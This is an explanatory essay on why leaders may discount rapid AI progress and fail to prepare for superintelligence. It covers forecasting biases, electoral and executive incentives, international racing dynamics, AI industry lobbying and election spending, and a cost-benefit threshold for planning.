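Some apparent inaction reflects a decision to go faster. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A department that believes this may be taking advanced AI very seriously, even if it does little to prepare for losing control of it. Among respondents to the survey, 27% leaned towards speed, 32% leaned towards safety, and 38% wanted a balance.

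The AI company leaders who want a slowdown have asked governments to act but have not stopped their own companies, and METR's assessment suggests that Anthropic has sped up.

### What would show that leaders underestimate AI?

A leader underestimates superintelligence if they give it a lower probability than the evidence supports. Failing to plan for it doesn't show that a leader underestimates it, because someone who puts the chance at 40% may still not prepare. A low estimate alone doesn't show it either, since many of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 also thought full automation by mid-century was very unlikely.

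A low probability would be stronger evidence of underestimation if the reasons for it were poor. For example, a minister might put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 1% because AI can't do a certain task, then keep the same figure after learning that it already can. Repeated errors in one direction would also be evidence. A finance ministry that repeatedly forecast too little AI progress would have good reason to suspect its method.

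The available evidence only partly meets this test. The national security respondents don't seem to be underestimating AI themselves, since they give earlier dates than most experts, but their comments suggest that some of their colleagues are. Asked what the community most misunderstood, they most often pointed to the speed of progress, and one wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." They work with these officials and know how agencies plan, but people who specialise in a subject often think their colleagues neglect it. Some respondents also complained that leaders overestimate what AI can do now and underestimate how hard it is to fit into military equipment.

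The evidence shows that legislators pay the subject little public attention, but it reveals very little about their private beliefs. LEAP's question about AGI would be a good one to ask them because the answer is a probability and a date, which researchers could compare directly with experts' answers. Asking again a year later would show whether legislators' views had changed with the evidence.

Executives have at least come to expect more from AI as it has advanced. Between early 2025 and the following winter, British executives raised their forecast of AI's effect on productivity from 1.5% to 1.9%, and their forecast of job losses from 0.8% to 1.4%. They made these forecasts before the mathematical results and METR's assessment of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, so the forecasts cannot show whether executives have ignored that evidence. By early 2029, it will be possible to compare the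 forecasts with what happened at their firms. If AI has transformed many of those firms by then, the 60% who expected no effect on productivity will have been badly wrong, along with most of the economists.

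## Which errors of judgement lead people to discount rapid AI progress?

People can have good reasons to doubt that AI will keep improving quickly, such as a shortage of electricity or of training tasks that software can score, but they can also doubt it because of a mistake in reasoning. Psychologists have tested several such mistakes, mostly in experiments unrelated to AI. The results show which mistakes are common, but not whether a particular minister or executive has made one.

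### Exponential growth bias

People tend to expect a growing quantity to increase by a similar amount again. If it has been multiplying, each increase is larger than the last, and their forecasts soon fall far behind. Psychologists call this error exponential growth bias.

Suppose METR's time horizon is 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months. On that trend, it was about 2.7 hours a year ago and will be about 270 hours in a year. Someone who expects it to gain the same number of hours as it did last year, about 24, would predict about 51 hours. Over two years, the doubling trend gives about 2,700 hours, while adding 24 hours a year gives about 75.

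The horizon would reach 270 hours if the trend held, which it may not. But a forecast of 51 hours also makes an assumption about the trend, which is that the doubling time will lengthen to about 13 months. Even at METR's older pace of doubling every seven months, the horizon would reach about 89 hours. A chip shortage may cause a slowdown as severe as the 51-hour forecast requires, but a person who simply added 24 hours has assumed that slowdown without noticing.

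In experiments published in 1975, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extend exponential series by intuition. For example, the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 grows by a factor of about 2.7 at each step and reaches 22,026 five steps later. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) describes a simple model that fitted the 1975 answers, in which people multiply by too small a factor. If the true growth factor is e^b, they use about e^(βb), where β is typically below 0.2. With β at 0.2, a factor of 2.7 shrinks to 1.2, and someone who starts from 148 gets to about 400 after five steps instead of 22,026.

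In the 1978 paper, people did no better when they saw more of the series, so another year of points on METR's chart may not correct the error. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* found a much smaller error when the numbers went down, although even then only about a quarter of the people who saw figures extended them correctly. People might therefore follow AI progress better if they saw how fast the cost of a given task was falling.

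*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments that tested the bias on Americans in the second half of March 2020. In the first, people guessed the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses rose in nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they had not simply thought that the outbreak was small. They underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

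In another experiment, everyone read the current number of cases and learned that it was doubling every three days. One group estimated the number 15 days ahead. The other group first estimated four intermediate numbers, three days apart, and their final estimates were 173% higher than the first group's. They also supported social distancing and a lockdown more, so the error affected which policies people wanted, though this result was statistically less certain (p = 0.024) than the difference in estimates.

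The wording of a question can matter even more. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) told 459 students at Swiss universities about a country with 974 cases. They described the same growth in two ways and asked about it in two ways.

| How the growth was described | Question | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who underestimated the growth |
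|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases in 30 days | About 1 million | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Cases in 30 days | About 1 million | 256,000 | 67% |
| 26% a day | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 21% |

METR reports doubling times, which is the better format, but two-thirds of the students who saw doubling times still underestimated the number of cases. An official who briefs a minister would probably do better to ask when AI will be able to complete year-long projects than how long its time horizon will be next year. The type of chart matters too. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* tested 122 people during the pandemic and found the largest underestimates when charts used an ordinary linear scale. Benjamin Todd, who follows AI closely, made a similar mistake when he read benchmark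 scores on a linear scale.

### Waiting until the effects are visible

Normalcy bias is the tendency to treat the first signs of an emergency as part of ordinary life. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire, then let smoke into the room through a vent. 75% of the students who were alone reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. Many who didn't report it decided that it was steam or something from the air conditioning. People look to one another to decide whether something is an emergency, so a group can be too slow to react when everyone in it seems calm.

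In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), the policy analyst Samuel Hammond compares the release of ChatGPT to the sea drawing back before a tsunami while most people on the beach carried on as before. His title contrasts people who wait to observe AI's effects with people who extend the trend. He cites University of Pennsylvania researchers who argued that METR's exponential trend was really an S-shaped curve about to level off. The day their paper appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that stayed on the exponential trend. Those two data points were evidence against an imminent plateau, but they could not rule out a later one.

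People who wait for visible evidence before planning for a new technology have often been right, but exponential growth gives them little warning. Those who waited for driverless taxis to appear avoided planning around a decade of broken promises. But a weed that doubles its area every day and covers a pond on day 30 covers less than 1% of the water on day 23. A gardener who waits until it covers a tenth of the pond has just over three days left before it covers all of it.

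Waiting is a mistake only when responding takes longer than the warning period. A firm that can buy new software in a month loses little by waiting to see what works, but a government that takes five years to build a power line cannot wait that long. Normal employment figures should not reassure that government much either, since most of AI's effect on the economy may come late.

### Judging AI by old or weak models

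Most people form an opinion of a technology by trying it, and few try it again every few months. This is usually sensible, because last year's car or dishwasher is a good guide to this year's, but it works badly for AI. Someone who gave up on chatbots in March 2023 may have been using the first version of GPT-4, which had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes. METR's latest figure is 27 hours, about 460 times as long, although METR used different tasks to measure it. People who only ask a free chatbot for recipes may also never see an AI agent work on a problem for hours.

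Experienced policy specialists can make this mistake too. In *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?* (December 2025), Cole Donovan, a former official in the White House science office, complained of massive investment in "fancy predictive text models that are bad at math". AI had reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad five months earlier, and within a year of the article it had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Donovan's other objections don't depend on how good AI is at mathematics. He points out that nobody knows how to measure superintelligence, and fears that governments will neglect climate change because they expect AI to solve it.

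The political scientist David Karpf avoids the mistake but remains sceptical. In *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, Karpf (2026) writes that he cannot judge AI's code because he doesn't program. He accepts that coding tools have improved a great deal because programmers he respects find them useful. But he regards this as a "bounded" change that matters mainly to people who write code. A better chatbot would not settle whether he is right, because his claim is about how far progress will spread.

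### Treating a strange conclusion as a false one

A machine that outthinks every human sounds like science fiction, and people judge arguments partly by whether they already believe the conclusion. In 1983 the psychologist Jonathan Evans and colleagues asked people whether conclusions followed logically from given statements. People accepted 89% of the valid conclusions that were believable, but only 56% of the valid ones that were not.

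Outside a logic test, it is reasonable to be suspicious of an argument with an incredible conclusion, because one of its premises may be false. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) argues that crazy things rarely happen, so extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. He is broadly sympathetic to sceptics about imminent superintelligence, but he thinks their best arguments show at most that believers are wrong about speed and scale, not direction.

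The principle also requires people to change their minds when the evidence arrives. Suppose someone gives a strange claim a 1% chance, then sees evidence that is 20 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The chance should rise to about 17%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength should raise it to about 80%, and a person who still says 1% at that point is no longer being cautious. Williams notes that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AI only a 2.3% chance of an Olympiad gold by 2025. That could have been a reasonable starting point, but people who held such views should have revised them considerably after July 2025.

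People also start from different assumptions, so they can disagree without either side being biased. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes the two groups as remaining far apart even when they had incentives to find common ground, and suggests that the cause may be their starting beliefs rather than their beliefs about AI. An economist who starts from 150 years of steady growth needs more evidence to expect explosive growth than someone who starts from ten years of AI benchmarks.

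Some people give arguments for doubting rapid AI progress, and these deserve an answer on their merits. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi calls the claim that AI will probably become smarter than people by 2030 "completely baseless". She argues, in part, that nobody can specify the operations a machine would need to carry out to build a smarter machine. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, replies that by this reasoning nobody could predict any invention without already knowing how to make it. Developers also don't specify the operations a model uses to prove a theorem, because training finds them. Hattiangadi's argument is a good reason to be uncertain about recursive self-improvement, but not to dismiss it.

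### Distrust of the people giving the warning

People may discount warnings about AI because many of the loudest come from companies that sell it. In a study published in 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles but attributed them to different sources. On balance, about 23% of readers moved towards an article's view when they trusted the source, compared with about 7% when they did not. One article, which some students believed came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, argued that atomic submarines were feasible, and the United States launched one three years after the study was published.

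People have real reasons to distrust AI companies. Donovan, a longtime supporter of fusion energy, hears the same promise in fusion and AI, that utopia is one more round of investment away. Anthropic acknowledged, in a passage Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, that AI companies had not yet delivered on their "big promises to benefit the world". Executives whose predicted dates have repeatedly been too early should not expect much trust when they give another.

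The charge of self-interest has been most prominent in the dispute between Anthropic and David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar and now co-chair of the president's science and technology council. In October 2025, Sacks accused the company of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering", according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025). Regulatory capture means that an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. In November 2026, Sacks used the same term when Dario Amodei proposed audits, evaluators inside AI companies and a wait before a new model could help build the next. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that big developers can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, while makers of small custom models cannot.

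He has a point about fixed costs, because a $5 million audit would bankrupt a start-up but is trivial for a company with billions in revenue. Amodei has said that Anthropic tries very hard to make proposals that disadvantage the leading AI companies, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Which of them is right depends mostly on whom the law would cover. A law that applied only to the few developers of the strongest models would put nearly all of the cost on them, while one that also covered every firm that customises a small model would protect those developers from competition.

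Others share Sacks's distrust, across party lines. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) wants regulation and calls Trump a fool for opposing it, but would not let Anthropic and OpenAI design it. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders and coming to see them as a political liability.

But the charge of regulatory capture concerns what the law should be, and AI could be improving very quickly even if Amodei's plan would enrich Anthropic. In a podcast quoted in MRC Free Speech America's *David Sacks calls out Anthropic's regulatory plot* (2026), Sacks allowed that the company's motives might be ideological but objected that its proposals would have the same effect regardless. He separately told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI "is becoming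 a panic", which is a claim about the danger and needs its own evidence.

How far to discount an AI company's warning depends on how likely the company would be to give it if there were no danger. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that AI is about to become dangerous, and a 90% chance that the company would warn you if it were. If the company would also warn you 60% of the time when there was no danger, because warnings make its product sound powerful, its warning should raise your estimate only to about 14%. If it would do so only 10% of the time, the warning should raise your estimate to 50%. Even if self-interest makes a warning nearly worthless as evidence of danger, the warning isn't evidence of safety.

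A company's actions can be more informative when they require a sacrifice. In September, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down themselves and stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Amodei later disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule. This is some evidence that the company's concern is sincere, though six weeks is a modest sacrifice. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, also judged that Anthropic's leaders were not faking their concern. Their sincerity counters the accusation of fear-mongering, but it doesn't show that superintelligence is near, because sincere people can be wrong.

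A company's motives don't matter when there is independent evidence for its claims. Anyone with the right software can check a formal proof, whether or not the company that produced it is preparing to sell shares. METR can test public models on its own tasks, but its assessment of Anthropic's internal progress is less independent because Anthropic chose which evidence readers could see. A sceptical minister can therefore accept what AI has done in mathematics while reserving judgement about how much it speeds up a company's research.

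### Biases that lead people to expect too much

Detailed stories seem more likely than they are. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a second group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group's estimates were more than three times as high on average, although the added condition could only make the outcome less likely.

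Readers can misjudge a scenario such as *AI 2027* by believing all of it because it is vivid, or by rejecting superintelligence because one detail proved wrong. If a story has five steps and each has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about a 17% chance of happening. But superintelligence could also arrive by another route, so it is more likely than any one story about how it arrives.

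People who spend their time with others who expect superintelligence may also become too sure of it. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) compares attending a conference on the risks of AGI to attending a service for someone else's religion. That is one visitor's impression, but experiments support the worry. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as the population density of Switzerland, and let some of them see others' answers before revising their own. Those students' estimates moved closer together without becoming more accurate as a group, and the students became more confident. Forecasters with the shortest AI timelines may have the same problem, since many of them read one another's work.

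Growth curves also flatten, because growth uses up whatever it depends on. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, note that exponential growth usually takes place within limits, and that S-shaped logistic curves may fit better in the long run. For example, the United States had about 200,000 recorded coronavirus cases at the end of March 2020. Had they kept doubling every three days, there would have been about 205 million a month later. There were just over a million, largely because people stayed at home. People who underestimated growth in March would have forecast April's cases more accurately than anyone who extended the exponential.

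It is hard to see a limit coming. Imagine that AI's time horizon follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours, and that it would double every 3.6 months if there were no ceiling:

| | Exponential growth | Logistic growth with a ceiling of 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| In one year | 270 hours | 220 hours |
| In two years | 2,700 hours | 740 hours |

After a year, the two forecasts would still differ by less than the uncertainty in METR's recent measurements. Forecasters therefore have to explain either what will cause a plateau or why nothing will interrupt the exponential trend.

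### Explaining a belief does not refute it

In *Why smart people make weak arguments*, joshdmay attributes intellectuals' criticism of AI to anxiety that it will make their skills less valuable and lower their status. A critic could equally say that AI researchers foresee superintelligence because it makes their work the most important in history. Even if both explanations are true, they don't affect what AI's time horizon will be next year.

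A belief that comes from a bias may still be correct. The person who added 24 hours to METR's figure used a bad method, but would be right if a shortage of chips slowed progress enough. Finding the bias removes that person's reason for expecting 51 hours, but a forecast of 270 hours still needs evidence about chips, algorithms and how far AI can automate research.

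## How do incentives discourage leaders from preparing?

A leader can judge the evidence about AI correctly and still do little, because preparation takes money and effort now, while most of the benefits would come later and go to other people. The best studies of how voters and investors treat leaders who prepare are about natural disasters and ordinary business decisions, so they apply to superintelligence only by analogy. There is evidence about AI itself on lobbying, elections and rivalry with China.

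### Voters and disasters

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares federal spending on natural disasters with votes in American presidential elections. The spending covers both relief after a disaster, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood defences that limit the damage. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

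Healy and Malhotra compared county results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with the spending in the three years before each one. They adjusted statistically for counties that always favour one party and for years that are bad for whichever party holds the White House. In effect, they tested whether the president's party did unusually well in a county after the government had spent unusually large amounts there. They also adjusted for disaster damage and the party's previous share of the vote.

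Healy and Malhotra found that raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.77 percentage points. Nationally, each additional vote cost about $27,000 in relief. They detected no gain in votes from spending on disaster preparedness.

Preparedness spending was still good value. A 1% increase, about $6.7 million, reduced damage over the next four-year election cycle by about 0.105%, or $49.4 million, so each dollar saved about $7.37. Flood defences keep working after that, and Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar saves about $15 in total, after allowing for wear and for later savings being worth less than immediate ones. The first-cycle estimate is imprecise, and its standard error implies that the saving could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13 per dollar. It is also an average for past projects, and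 the next project might save less if the government had already chosen the most urgent ones.

In "Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy", Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. Short-sightedness may not be the main reason, because voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals and gave no detectable credit for shared relief such as clearing debris, which also helps people straight away. If voters treat AI the same way, politicians will get little credit for preparing, because work such as testing dangerous models doesn't pay individuals directly.

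Later research disputes the idea that voters don't care about preparedness. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, the 2035 Initiative's summary of a 2022 paper by Sarah Anderson and colleagues, adds that legislators typically think the public prefers relief. The earlier and later findings could both be right, since people may approve of flood defences but not know who paid for them when they vote. In that case, a politician who publicised the preparations might win some credit.

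Leaders can also be blamed for preparing for something that never happens. In 1976, after a soldier died of swine flu, President Gerald Ford launched a programme to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million people were vaccinated, a few hundred of them developed a paralysing nerve disorder, and the epidemic never came. The head of the federal public health agency lost his job. If a minister thinks there is a 20% chance of superintelligence within ten years, then by that estimate there is an 80% chance that preparing for it will look unnecessary when the decade ends.

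### Short-term pressure on executives

Chief executives have even less time to benefit from preparing. The median chief executive of a large American company has been in the job for about five years, and much of a chief executive's pay depends on annual profits or the share price over the next few years.

Suppose a firm sees a 20% chance that a shock from AI will cost it $500 million in the next ten years. It could avoid the loss by spending $5 million a year on preparations. These would cost at most $50 million and save $100 million on average, so shareholders should want them. But if the risk is spread evenly over the decade, an executive who plans to leave in three years has only about a 6% chance of seeing the shock. The other 94% of the time, the preparations will only have reduced the profits on which the executive's bonus depends.

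Executives admit to making this kind of trade-off. In a survey of 401 financial executives that John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal published in 2005, 80% said they would cut spending on things such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target, and 55% said they would delay a new project even if the delay cost the company a little value. In 2017, Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen found a similar pattern in companies' accounts. Investment grew more slowly when more of the chief executive's shares were about to become free to sell. Boards had set those dates years earlier, so a sudden shortage of good projects is unlikely to explain the result.

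Neither study was about AI, and investors do accept some distant pay-offs. They have put enormous sums into AI companies whose largest profits, if they come, are years away. They may be more willing to pay for growth than for protection against a loss.

Investors also want quick returns from AI. In a late 2025 Teneo survey, 53% of investors expected spending on AI to pay off within six months, while 84% of chief executives at large companies thought it would take longer. That pressure gives executives good reason to adopt AI agents quickly and less reason to spend months planning for what could go wrong.

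Executives take a risk when they are more cautious than their competitors. In July 2007, just before the financial crisis, Citigroup's chief executive, Chuck Prince, explained why his bank was still financing risky takeovers: "As long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance." If he had stopped early, he would have lost business to other banks every quarter until the crash showed he was right. Doing what other banks did didn't protect him either, and he resigned that November after huge losses.

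### When restraint is costly

Countries can face the same problem. Suppose countries A and B each choose whether to hold back or to race to build more powerful AI. If neither races, each gets a payoff of 100. If only one races, it gains 40 and the other loses 40. But each country that races also adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. The table shows the average payoffs, with A's first.

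| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 100, 100 | 48, 112 |
| A races | 112, 48 | 60, 60 |

If B holds back, A gets 112 by racing and 100 by holding back. If B races, A gets 60 by racing and 48 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So they both race and get 60 each, although each would get 100 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

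The result depends on how dangerous racing is. Let d be the chance of disaster that each racing country adds, and a the advantage from racing alone. A country gains by racing when

(1 − d) × (100 + a) > 100, which means d < a / (100 + a)

With these payoffs, the condition is the same if the other country is already racing. When a is 40, the threshold is about 29%. If each racing country adds some risk, but less than that, both would gain from holding back together, but each does better by racing. Above 29%, a country does better by holding back even if its rival races.

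A leader who thinks the risk is tiny might see no dilemma. Suppose each country that races adds only 5 percentage points of risk, and racing brings enough new medicines and other benefits to raise each country's payoff from 100 to 115 if both race and avoid disaster. Each then gets an average of 103.5 when both race, which is better than the 100 it gets when both hold back. So two governments could disagree about a treaty because they disagree about the danger, even if neither is selfish.

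President Trump, for example, opposes a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). His fear corresponds to the outcome in the table where the United States gets 48 and China gets 112.

People who defend this position have a serious case. China might sign an agreement and break it, as the Soviet Union did when it joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Defenders may also think that an authoritarian government with superintelligence would be as bad as an accident. And a country needs a large lead to stop for safety tests without being overtaken.

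That last argument works only if the leading country uses its lead to stop. Cheating on an AI agreement might also be harder to hide than a biological weapons programme, because training the strongest models takes large data centres and chips from a few manufacturers. Better algorithms, however, could make smaller sites dangerous. If each country could see what the other was doing and faced the same choice every year, a gain of 12 from cheating would be outweighed by a loss of 40 in every later year. But those later losses may not deter a government that expects the first superintelligence to settle the contest for good.

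Competition with China is an argument against slowing AI development, but a government that wants to win the race can still prepare, for example by protecting its companies' models from theft or planning for sudden unemployment.

Companies have a similar dilemma. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to its rivals, but it might gain from a rule that slowed them all. This could be why the heads of AI companies ask for laws while they continue to build. Their behaviour fits the table, but a company that wanted to look responsible without giving anything up would also behave this way.

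### Warnings that get lost inside organisations

Even a leader who wants to act depends on an organisation. The business professors Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins call a disaster that an organisation should have seen coming a "predictable surprise". MDWiki's *Predictable surprise* gives their definition: some people know about the problem, it is getting worse and it will probably become a crisis, but those in charge don't prioritise it or respond too slowly. To prevent one, an organisation has to recognise the threat, prioritise it and mobilise the resources to stop it, according to a summary by the company ISTARI. The American national security officials who expect human-level AI by the early 2030s have recognised a possible threat, so if their institutions are failing, they are probably failing to prioritise it or to mobilise resources.

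Bazerman and Watkins use the attacks of 11 September 2001 as one of their main examples. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that CIA director George Tenet had written in December 1998 that America was at war with al-Qaeda and that he wanted no resources spared. His memo had little effect. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix warned that Osama bin Laden might be sending people to American flight schools. A month later, agents in Minneapolis arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who had aroused suspicion at one of these schools, but nobody connected the arrest with the Phoenix warning. CIA staff had also known since early 2000 that a suspected al-Qaeda member held an American visa, but he was not put on a watchlist until late August 2001. Nobody had both responsibility for the whole problem and the power to get information from every agency.

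Superintelligence could easily end up being no department's responsibility. If AI can help hackers, design viruses and replace clerks, it concerns the ministries of defence, health and employment, and each can reasonably assume another is dealing with it.

Warnings can also become milder as they move up an organization. After the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the official inquiry, found that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets had advised against flying because of the cold. Their managers reversed the advice, and the senior NASA officials who approved the launch never heard about the dispute. Some people also prefer not to know about a problem. Bazerman told the Harvard Gazette (2014)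 that busy people often don't investigate a puzzling sign because they doubt that bad news would make them happier.

These cases make organisational failure look easier to avoid than it is. Officials receive many warnings that come to nothing, and only investigators looking back after a disaster know which ones mattered. The cases are also analogies, and the evidence that organisations treat warnings about AI the same way is mostly anecdotal.

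There is more direct evidence that governments are short of people who can judge such warnings. Stanford's AI Index reported that about 65% of new AI PhDs from American and Canadian universities in 2021 went into industry, while under 2% went into government. Governments can hire people later in their careers or borrow them from companies, but they have to compete with AI companies' salaries.

### Lobbying and campaign money

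AI companies also spend a good deal to influence what governments do. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and Quartz (2026) report these disclosures of federal lobbying for April to June 2026:

| Company | Lobbying in three months |
|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million |
| Amazon | $4.36 million |
| Google | $3.57 million |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
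| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

In the following three months, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

The totals don't show how much of this money was spent opposing safety rules. Meta's lobbyists also worked on privacy and online child safety, and Anthropic listed AI safety standards among its lobbying subjects. PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* cites a Financial Times report that AI companies were trying to halt tougher regulation and to influence rules on data centres and model testing. But the government had just restricted access to Anthropic's models, which gave the company another reason to spend more.

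Spending on elections was much larger. AI companies, their executives and investors gave more than $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on campaigns as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two rival networks. Leading the Future, whose largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

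Their largest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, an AI safety law, who ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost the Democratic primary. The result is poor evidence that voters or donors punish politicians for acting on AI, because his side had more money and the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Other legislators might still conclude that writing an AI law is politically dangerous.

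It also contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety group and told POGO that all the money was on the side of no regulation.

Anthropic has responded to criticism of its own giving by saying that its $40 million went to Public First Action, a related nonprofit, solely for public education and policy work. Anthropic (2026) states that the group cannot use the money to influence the election of any candidate. In a press release that Axios (2026) quoted, the company said it was trying to "raise the salience of this urgent policy debate". Such a restriction may have a limited effect, because the donation can free a group's other money for elections.

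According to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, Brockman decided not to fulfil a $50 million pledge he and his wife had made to Leading the Future. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The election results support Altman. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive general-election race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated shortly before the vote that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Most of the rest had gone to primaries, and the largest network then spent mainly on safe seats. Even when spending doesn't win an election, it can lead legislators to drop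 bills to avoid becoming targets. It is hard to measure how often this happens, and the spending figures alone can't show it.

### Do voters reward action on AI?

American politicians may have more to gain from preparing for AI than the disaster research suggests. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported by Fortune, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while just under half said the same about competing with China. A Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) in March found that 74% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, up from 69% a year before.

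The public is also worried about superintelligence in particular. Blue Rose Research (2026) asked more than 8,500 Americans what would happen if AI became more intelligent than humans, and 69% expected the result to be mostly harmful.

Polls about voting are less reliable. According to Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), 76% of voters prefer a candidate "who supports regulating AI because the risks it poses are so large". That wording includes a reason for supporting regulation, which usually leads more people to choose that answer. People who want regulation may also vote mainly on prices or immigration. In the October poll, few Americans thought that either party was better at handling AI, so neither has yet won many votes on the issue, though a party that took it up convincingly might.

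In November, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger about data centres helped Democrats win control of Congress. But people can oppose a data centre because of its noise or its effect on their electricity bills, without thinking about superintelligence. A politician who blocks one gives nearby residents a visible result, much as disaster relief does. Hiring experts to test AI models would be less visible, and the midterms provided little evidence of whether voters would reward it.

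## How likely must superintelligence be to justify planning now?

A government doesn't have to think superintelligence is probable before it starts to prepare. A cheap measure that would prevent a large loss can be worth taking at a probability of 10%, or even 2%, while an expensive one that would achieve little may not be worth taking even if superintelligence is certain.

### The argument and its threshold

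The usual argument for planning now has four premises:

1. There is a real chance that superintelligence will arrive within the period that governments and companies plan for.
2. If it arrives and nobody has prepared, it will probably cause large losses.
3. Some preparations would reduce those losses, but only if people start before they know whether superintelligence is coming.
4. These preparations cost less than they would save on average, after allowing for the chance that superintelligence never arrives.

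If all four premises are true, governments and companies should start those preparations now. Most of the public debate is about the first premise. People who expect AI to spread slowly through the economy can accept the first premise but doubt the second. People who think nobody can plan for an unknown system doubt the third.

The fourth premise comes down to a short formula. Let C be the cost of preparing, L the loss that superintelligence would cause an unprepared society, and e the fraction of that loss that preparation would remove. If p is the probability of superintelligence, preparation saves p × e × L on average, so it is worth buying when

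p > C / (e × L)

Suppose a country could spend $1 billion preparing for superintelligence. Without preparation, superintelligence would cost it $200 billion, roughly the damage Hurricane Katrina did in today's prices. Preparation would cut that loss by 5%, saving $10 billion if superintelligence arrived, so the threshold probability is 1/10, or 10%. The table changes one figure at a time.

| Case | Cost ($ billion) | Loss ($ billion) | Share of loss removed | Threshold |
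|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 200 | 5% | 10% |
| Preparation costs three times as much | 3 | 200 | 5% | 30% |
| The loss is five times as large | 1 | 1,000 | 5% | 2% |
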